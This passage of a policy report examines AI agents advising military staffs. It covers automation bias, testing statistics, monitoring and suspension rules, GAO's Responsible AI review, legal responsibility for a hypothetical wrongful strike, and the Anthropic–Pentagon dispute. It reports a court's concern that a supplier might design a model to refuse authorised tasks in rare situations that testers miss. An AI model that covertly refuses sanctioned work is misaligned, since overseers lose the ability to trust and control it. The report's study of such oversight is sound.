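The Israeli experiments tested only the first of these. More information removed the participants' distrust of software, but this doesn't show that they became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A link to the original drone picture may therefore help more than a paragraph explaining the agent's confidence, if the officer has time to open it.

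Participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the results can't show how much answering first helped. The results may also understate automation bias in a headquarters where an officer sees the recommendation first. The aircraft and Israeli experiments didn't test planted errors, limits on volume or a second reviewer, so the case for these measures here rests on reasoning and arithmetic.

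Planted errors are riskier in live work than in an exercise. The software would have to withdraw each one as soon as the officer answered, before it could reach a driver or a gun crew. Limiting volume instead would leave many correct recommendations unread. At ten minutes each, one reviewer can check 48 of the 200 recommendations in a shift. If she takes them in random order, she will miss about 137 correct ones. If an agent picks the 48, its ranking will determine which ones she never sees. The headquarters could reduce the loss by letting low-risk actions go ahead within preset limits and having her review the rest.

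A second reviewer who also catches 70% of errors would cut the number that get through from six to about two, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. But if either reviewer could reject a recommendation alone, they would together reject about 18 correct ones instead of nine. A second check is less useful when time is short. Two hurried reviewers who each catch 20% of errors would together let about 13 through. If they split the list instead, and the extra time let each catch 70%, six would get through. A second check is therefore worth adding only after the first reviewer has enough time.

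### More time to think, or more decisions

Supporters of these tools argue that they leave people more time for judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, "in a perfect world", software could handle technical details, leaving users to concentrate on strategic choices and compliance with the laws of war. In the DASH 3 experiment, software took less than a minute to produce plans that took people about 19 minutes.

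Critics expect commanders to use the time saved to make more decisions. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that when armed forces measure success by the speed and scale of targeting, human judgement may become a procedure. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. He argues that armed forces often spare lawful targets, partly because they lack the capacity to attack them all, and worries that software removes this restraint. He presents this as a theoretical argument and says it remains unclear whether armies without such systems would cause much less destruction.

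An agent that prepares options faster can give a staff more time to weigh each decision or let it make more decisions. Suppose a staff spends 50 minutes preparing options for each decision and ten minutes weighing them, and so makes eight decisions in an eight-hour day. If agents cut the preparation to five minutes, the staff could still make eight decisions and weigh each for 55 minutes, or it could keep weighing each for ten minutes and make 32. A planning staff that has to choose one river crossing will probably use the extra time to think, while a targeting staff whose superiors count targets will probably make more decisions.

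Records from before and after a headquarters adopts agents could show whether the supporters or the critics are right. The useful measures are how many decisions each officer makes in a day, how long each decision takes, and how often the officer opens the original evidence. If the supporters are right, officers should spend longer on each decision and make about as many as before, whereas if the critics are right, officers should make more decisions and spend the same time or less on each. Researchers would also need to compare a similar headquarters without agents, because the pace of a war can change at the same time as the software.

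The refusal rate is harder to interpret. If officers refuse 2% of recommendations, the software may be excellent or the officers may have stopped reading. To find out which, auditors could plant errors and count how many the officers catch, or re-examine a random sample of approved and refused recommendations once better information arrives. Response times should be easy to collect, since a system that logs its activity can record when each request appears on an officer's screen and when the officer answers it.

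## Testing, monitoring and institutional oversight

Planting errors in an agent's work can show how well officers check it. Someone also has to decide whether the agent is good enough to use, and whether it still is six months later. Those decisions need evidence from many cases and an organisation with the staff and authority to act on it.

### Four levels of testing

Testers can examine the language model alone, one agent, the connected system, or the system together with the staff who will use it. For the fuel convoy and the damaged bridge, the tests might look like this:

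| Level | A suitable test | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Give it 1,000 engineering reports and check whether it finds the load limit in each | The agent retrieves the wrong report |
| Agent | Have it look up the limits of real bridges in the database | The next agent misuses a correct answer |
| Connected system | Have all the agents turn an order into a route and a fuel request | Officers approve a bad plan or reject a good one |
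| System and staff | Have a trained staff plan the convoy with the agents, under time pressure | Another staff, or a real enemy, produces different results |

Agents that pass individual tests can still fail when connected, for example if a route agent's plan has trucks refuelling halfway and a supply agent's plan does not. Only a test of the connected system would reveal this mismatch.

A connected system can also pass its tests and then fail when staff use it. A system that attaches an accurate warning to every doubtful record works as intended, but the warnings help only if officers act on them. According to CNN's sources, commanders approved strikes in Iran despite such warnings.

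A weak component doesn't always make a weak system. A model that makes mistakes in arithmetic may do no harm if an ordinary program does the sums. Tests of single components are still useful, because they require few resources and make the cause of a failure easier to find.

The Pentagon's disclosures about its testing don't cover all four levels. Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests $1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions* reports that red-team trials of language models for healthcare found more than 800 potential problems. Those trials provide little evidence about how an agent that orders blood for a field hospital would perform. The CDAO has cleared GenAI.mil for sensitive data, but that clearance doesn't measure how often its answers are right.

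Users are also building their own agents. In April, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted a Pentagon official named Glassman as saying that staff were under pressure to use AI during the war with Iran and were "innovating on their own". Each of these agents has its own instructions and data, so testing the underlying model isn't enough to show that the agent is reliable.

### How much a clean record proves

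If an agent fails each task with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the largest plausible failure rate after such a run by setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, so the method is called the rule of three.

After 300 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. An agent that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. The table applies the rule to a headquarters that receives 200 recommendations a day and where an expert needs ten minutes to grade each test case.

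| Trials, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate | Hours of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 | 5 |
| 300 | 1% | 2 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 500 |

Two wrong fuel orders a day might be tolerable, but one failure every five days would be far too many for recommendations that could lead to a strike, and 3,000 trials without a failure couldn't rule out that rate. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 470 trials in total to bring it back to 1%.

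This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times. If an agent that succeeds in a scenario once will always succeed in it, the 300 runs count as only ten independent trials, and the agent could still fail in up to 26% of scenarios. The real limit would probably lie between the two figures, because repeated runs of a language model vary somewhat.

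The trials must also match the conditions in which the agent will work. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of the time with current data but 10% of the time with data two days old. It has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials with current data without a failure. If an enemy then jams the network so that a third of tasks rely on old data, the failure rate rises to 3.4%, or about seven failures a day. An enemy may also look for conditions in which the agent fails and create them. The rule of three applies to cases drawn at random from the test conditions, so it gives no bound on the failure rate in cases the enemy has chosen.

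Test results go out of date when a new model replaces the old one. One expert working 40 hours a week would need about 12 weeks to grade 3,000 trials, and two more models might arrive in that time under the Pentagon's 30-day target. Three experts would need about four weeks. Results from the old model may suggest where to look for faults in the new one, but they don't count towards the new model's 3,000 trials.

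Frequent updates also give an unreliable agent more chances to pass a test by luck. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a supplier submitted 12 versions with that failure rate in a year, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one passed. Reusing the same 300 cases would raise the risk further, because developers could tune each version to them. Testers would need fresh cases and a record of every version that failed.

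### Watching an agent in use

No test can cover every condition in a war, so monitoring has to continue after deployment. GAO's framework for responsible use of AI by federal agencies includes continuous monitoring.

Monitoring starts with a log that lets an investigator reconstruct a recommendation. If an agent leaves a ford out of its options, the log should contain the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved, the options it dropped, what the officer saw on her screen and how she responded. It must include copies of the documents as they were at the time, because if a clerk has since corrected the ford's depth in the database, the current entry won't explain the mistake. Running the agent again may not help either, because a language model can give a different answer each time.

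A headquarters also needs to decide in advance what level of performance would lead it to restrict or stop the agent. Suppose auditors check 20 of the agent's 200 daily recommendations, and 2% of its recommendations are normally wrong. They might suspend the agent if they find five or more errors in 100 checks, which take five days. If the error rate stayed at 2%, this rule would cause a needless suspension about 5% of the time. If the rate rose to 6%, the rule would detect the change within those five days about 72% of the time, but the agent would have made about 60 wrong recommendations by then. Checking more recommendations each day would reveal the change sooner.

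Auditing an agent works only when auditors can tell what it got wrong. They can check a truck's load by weighing it the same day, but may not learn for weeks whether an enemy battalion was really in the forest. Incident reports may give an earlier warning of errors in such judgements. An officer who notices that the agent has left out a ford should report it even if she caught the mistake in time, because another headquarters using the same agent may miss it.

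The Pentagon has a weak record of sharing that kind of experience. FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* reports that officials at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, told GAO they weren't ready to contribute to a shared knowledge base on AI purchases. Their agencies' policies didn't require them to collect such lessons. The lessons concern contracts, including terms for testing, rather than failures in use. Without them, a command that buys an agent could still repeat another command's mistake.

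After finding a fault, a headquarters may want to roll the agent back to an earlier version. It can do this only if it has kept that version's model, instructions and data, and if the supplier is still willing to run it. Rollback also doesn't undo the effects of what the agent has already done, such as a convoy that has left on the wrong road. Shutting the agent down completely can leave a task half finished. Trucks might have their orders but no fuel waiting for them, so the headquarters needs a list of unfinished actions and staff who can complete them by hand.

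### GAO's review of Responsible AI

Responsible AI is the Pentagon's programme for putting its 2020 ethical principles into practice. Under a 2022 plan, the CDAO writes guidance, and the military services and agencies apply it to their own projects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined the programme's progress.

The Pentagon reported 378 AI use cases in February 2026. CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use case each, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI. It warned that ten cases can't show how common its findings are across the department.

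KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, quotes GAO's finding that six of the ten officials said their teams had "identified risk(s)" with using the system "in an operational environment". The other four projects are not necessarily safer, because their teams may not have looked for risks. Some of the projects were at an early stage.

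Seven officials said that the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three answered "don't know". The "don't know" answers are worrying because an agent's behaviour can change with each new model.

Press accounts differ on what four officials said about requirements, the written list of what a system must do. NPR reports that they said their projects' requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", the six priorities the Pentagon set in 2021. EconoTimes reports that they said no requirements matched the tenets. The first could mean that a project's requirements conflict with the tenets, while the second suggests that nobody wrote any with the tenets in mind. Either way, developers usually build and test what the requirements list, so they can easily leave out a safeguard that isn't listed.

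Other answers were more encouraging. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. But the survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy and the launch of Agent Network, so it can't show whether oversight has kept up since.

The survey also took place near the end of a long gap in central coordination. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are meant to solve shared problems, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

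The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was also short of staff. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, which meant one person for every 126 of the 378 use cases. The division doesn't have to approve each case, but three people can't give much help to that many projects. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

Some survey responses described gaps that more staff wouldn't immediately fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post that quotes the GAO report, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, where much command software runs. The Air Force said that it could see too little of the data and algorithms behind its suppliers' proprietary models. Testers can still measure such a model's behavior, but will find it harder to predict where it might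 fail.

The tenets also have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". The office that promotes the tenets is also responsible for speeding up the use of AI, so its leaders could neglect promoting them without anyone deciding to stop.

### The Pentagon's response and the cost of delay

The Pentagon agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. As of 22 October it had done neither, a GAO representative told NPR. CDAO officials had earlier told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was being restructured. Since August 2025 the office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the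 office's acting deputy, said the move had let it work faster and focus on delivering tools.

GAO has also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce. Three Democratic senators worried in a letter of 21 September 2026 that the department had put rapid adoption ahead of "effective governance", according to Military Times.

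Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that delay also has victims, and he has a point. In a January speech at SpaceX, he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. Suppose a route-planning agent would prevent one stranded convoy a month, and a full test takes three months. Three convoys would then be stranded because of the wait. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has a serious fault the test would find, testing first is worthwhile only if that fault would strand more than 30 convoys before anyone noticed it.

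It may be better to start using a route planner at once, with officers checking every route while testing continues. An agent that recommends targets should finish testing first, because its mistakes can kill people and cannot be undone. A single approval schedule for all agents would delay low-risk ones unnecessarily or allow high-risk ones into use too early.

The argument is a much weaker justification for leaving posts empty and cancelling meetings. The Pentagon's 2022 plan states that Responsible AI should speed up adoption, because people use systems they trust. Officials who wanted the council's advice in early 2025 had to manage without it, which may have slowed their projects. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as "operationally effective AI". A tester who finds that two agents have planned different refuelling points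 for the same trucks, for example, is helping to make the system both responsible and effective.

### The British rules

Britain has turned its principles into a formal directive. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to every Ministry of Defence project that includes AI, so it covers planning and supply software as well as weapons. It separates what staff "must" do, which is compulsory, from what they "should" do, which is not. Some chapters follow a system from planning and requirements through verification to later modification, and others cover suppliers and assurance.

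Responsible AI Senior Officers help each defence organisation apply the rules. A nominated person must also ensure that everyone working with AI is qualified for the system they use. The ministry offers templates for model cards (short documents that describe a model) and sets of questions for checking a model's safety and reliability.

The directive does not list approved or forbidden systems, because the ministry reasons that compliance depends on how a system performs a task, not on which task it performs. Two agents that both rank courses of action could therefore get different verdicts if only one shows officers its sources. This approach fits the evidence about agents better than a list would, but it leaves more to the judgement of the people applying it.

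The compulsory rules are also not absolute. In a cover note, the ministry calls them an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. This would be hardest to do during an urgent wartime purchase. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a discussion of how the procedure for urgent purchases might need to change for AI.

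The ministry's progress report, *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025), is written from the point of view of the officers responsible for applying the rules. GAO, by contrast, works for Congress and did not need the Pentagon's permission to report empty posts and missed meetings there.

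## Law and responsibility for decisions

Britain's directive and the Pentagon's tenets set out how armed forces should buy, test and run AI systems. The law of armed conflict governs what a force does with those systems' advice, and it has no separate rules for software. A commander who approves a strike recommended by an AI agent has the same duties as if a captain had recommended it.

### The duties of a commander who takes advice

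Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains most of the relevant rules. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties below as customary law, which binds all states.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. If an attacker doubts whether a place that civilians normally use, such as a school, is being used for military purposes, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that it isn't. If an AI agent labels a building as military with 55% confidence, the doubt remains and the presumption still applies.

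Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. An agent can estimate that a strike will kill eight civilians, but the commander must judge whether destroying one rocket launcher justifies those deaths, because the law gives no formula for weighing the two. If the software combines harm and advantage into one score, a programmer has already decided how to weigh them.

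The duty of precaution matters most when the advice comes from a machine. Planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. A commander with two minutes before a launcher fires may have to rely on one report, but that isn't enough if there is an hour and an available drone. If agents cut a staff's planning time by 18 minutes, more checks become feasible, so faster staff work can increase the checks the law requires.

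Courts judge a commander's decision on the information reasonably available to her at the time. She can also be criminally responsible for her subordinates' war crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An AI agent isn't a subordinate in this sense, since it can't commit a crime or serve a sentence. The doctrine does cover war crimes committed by the officers who operate the agent. If the agent makes a mistake, a prosecutor would have to examine what the people involved did.

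### State, commander, operator and supplier

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, even if no individual committed a crime. Victims can rarely enforce this, because foreign states are usually immune from lawsuits and international courts need the state's consent.

A commander's criminal liability depends largely on her state of mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must normally prove intent and knowledge, though the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for some attacks on civilians. The United States doesn't belong to the court. Its military law can punish a careless officer for dereliction of duty, a much less serious charge than a war crime.

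The operator who fires the weapon must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but if he has only a map reference, he usually can't tell whether the order is unlawful.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The first condition may be hard to meet for an AI agent, because nobody can specify its answers in advance.

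### A wrongful strike on the sawmill

Suppose an AI agent displays a 99% probability that there is a launcher inside a sawmill overlooking a bridge. The correct figure was 31%, but the agent had read five summaries of one villager's report and counted them as five witnesses. A brigade then destroys the sawmill. There was no launcher inside, and the strike kills 12 people who were sheltering there.

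| Person | What they knew | What they could have checked | Power to stop the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Families had moved into the sawmill, which she noted in a database the agent didn't search | Whether the sawmill was on a target list | None, because nobody told her about the plan |
| Staff officer | The 99% figure and the titles of five reports | The reports themselves, in ten minutes | She could refuse to forward the recommendation |
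| Commander | The agent had double-counted reports in a recent exercise | The sawmill, with a drone that was free for an hour | Full |
| Missile crew | The order and the map reference | Almost nothing | They could refuse only a clearly unlawful order |
| Supplier's engineer | The program sometimes treats summaries as separate reports | How often this happens | None that day, but he could have warned the brigade months earlier |

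The commander is most at risk of being held responsible. She had a reason to distrust the figure and a practicable way to check it, so she probably breached the duty to verify. That would make the state responsible and could end her career. Convicting her of a war crime would be much harder, because she believed she was attacking a launcher. The staff officer may face discipline for not opening the reports, but a superior who allowed only two minutes for each recommendation would share the blame.

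Now suppose that no drone was free, the launcher seemed about to fire, and neither the commander nor the staff officer had heard of the fault. The commander probably made a reasonable mistake, which isn't a violation. But the duty of precaution applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who order them. The state might therefore still be in breach if the officials who fielded the agent knew about the double counting and did nothing, though courts have hardly tested that argument.

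### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the responsibility-gap argument in a 2007 article about autonomous weapons. He argued that it is unfair to blame programmers for behaviour they couldn't predict or commanders for machines they couldn't control, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that using such a weapon is wrong if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

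Lawyers who reject the argument reply that someone always chooses to deploy a system and that states answer for their forces whatever tools they use. This reply is stronger for advice than for autonomous weapons, because with advice a person approves the strike. It is right in the first version of the sawmill case, because the commander had the facts, the time and the authority.

It is less convincing in the second version, where 12 people are dead and perhaps nobody broke the law. But that can happen without AI, because the law deliberately allows for honest mistakes in war. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people, after its crew mistook the building for one held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but filed no criminal charges, on the grounds that the attack was unintentional.

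Agents could make such outcomes more common by separating the people who know about a problem from those who can act on it. The analyst and the engineer each knew something that might have saved the people in the sawmill, but neither could stop the strike, and the agent passed on neither fact. Existing law assigns responsibility for a violation, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will have known enough to commit one. An armed force could narrow this gap by requiring a named officer to accept each of an agent's known faults in writing and tell the agent's users about it. An officer who hid a fault would then be guilty of breaching that duty.

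### What an investigator would need

A technical log can show what an agent retrieved and dropped, what the commander saw on her screen and when she answered. To judge whether people met their legal duties, an investigator would also need:

- the commander's reasons for treating the site as a military target, and the estimate of civilian harm she relied on
- the checks that were available, such as free drones, and why she didn't use them
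- the legal adviser's advice and the rules of engagement in force
- the supplier's warnings, the test results and the name of whoever accepted the known faults
- contrary evidence in other databases, such as the analyst's note

The military may hold the only copy of most of the relevant records. Anthropic can't see the prompts that the Pentagon gives its Claude models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An outside inquiry would therefore depend on the force under investigation to keep the records and hand them over.

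### Directive 3000.09 and weapons reviews

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Lawfare, it doesn't ban any type of weapon but requires an extra review for certain systems. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many Pentagon colleagues thought it prohibited autonomous weapons.

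The directive barely applies to agents that advise a staff. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which may find and prioritise targets for an operator to choose from. Gubrud (2015) pointed out that semi-autonomous weapons didn't need senior officials' certification, and the 2023 version kept that exemption. Under the usual reading, an agent that ranks buildings on a headquarters computer isn't part of a weapon system. The directive would apply if engineers connected the agent's ranking to a launcher.

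The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that many existing weapons fit several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their operating mode. An agent network could also be hard to classify if it waits for approval in one setting but not in another.

The policy is under revision. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text by late November. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need only an update.

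In April, without announcing it, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

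Article 36 of Additional Protocol I has a wider scope than the directive. It requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A program that schedules fuel deliveries is none of these. Some lawyers argue that software which shapes decisions to attack is a means or method of warfare, because it affects who is hit as directly as a gunsight does. Others would review only the weapon. The treaty doesn't settle the question, and few states publish their reviews. The United States isn't bound by Article 36 but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

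A state that accepted the broader reading would still have to decide what counts as new. A missile stays much the same for years, but the Pentagon wants new AI models within 30 days of release. An agent that a lawyer approved in March might be running on a different model by May. Reviewing every update in full would be slow, so a state could specify which changes require a fresh review, such as a new model or access to a new target database.

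### The demand for "any lawful use"

Commercial AI companies normally attach usage policies to their models, and these policies can forbid uses that the law allows. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

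The clause removes the supplier's limits but leaves the law and the Pentagon's own policies in place. The department can change or waive those policies, and the same memorandum created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute. The board can't waive the law of armed conflict, but its authority could, on its face, cover Directive 3000.09, which the memorandum doesn't mention.

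### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses as a condition for joining GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

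Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

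Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Law | Court | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in California | 27 August: designation unlawful |
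| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war, that it had demanded an "approval role" in operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later explained that Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. He also cited an executive's question about Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

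Judge Rita Lin in California found little evidence of a sabotage risk in the record. Neither side disputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, that the two sides were "very close". She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the statute. She also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

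In April the Washington judges refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in an active war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's action. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. He accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but said the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft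 Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

The two rulings disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Lin found that Anthropic can't interfere with a model already in use, while the majority in Washington worried that the company might build restrictions into a model before delivery. Pentagon testers examine each new version and might find such a restriction, but they could easily miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. Any supplier could build in such a refusal, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models.

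Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Based on three earlier cases, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it.

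The government's supporters make a democratic argument. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The argument has some merit, since voters can't remove a company's executives. But Anthropic's limits were terms of a contract that the Pentagon could decline, and the company had no technical means to enforce them.

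A victory for either side would settle little about advice from AI agents. An agent that summarised reports on the sawmill and ranked it for an officer's approval would apparently have complied with Anthropic's policy, because the officer would still have chosen the target. An "any lawful use" contract would also allow it. In the example, double counting led to the deaths of 12 people, and neither set of terms required anyone to test for that fault.

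### International positions and Congress

International talks have concentrated on weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limits on all others. It accepts that decision-support tools may help protect civilians but insists that people make the legal judgements. The mandate for UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva runs to the end of 2026. The talks work by consensus, so one state can block a treaty.

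In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. The resolution covers planning and intelligence software as well as weapons, but it isn't binding. The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, also dealt with more than weapons. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

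The United States and China agreed on one narrow point in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no means of verification. It also allows an AI agent to generate the warning that missiles are on the way, and a president with ten minutes to respond might have little other information.

Congress has done little about agents in command staffs. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09, but this helps only with systems the directive covers. The act also sets up a committee to study future AI, including agentic systems, and a team to develop common methods for assessing models. The Vanguard USA mentions a separate Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. If that bill had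 been law and its definition of an incident had included faults like double counting, the brigade might have learned what the engineer knew in time, before the strike on the sawmill.
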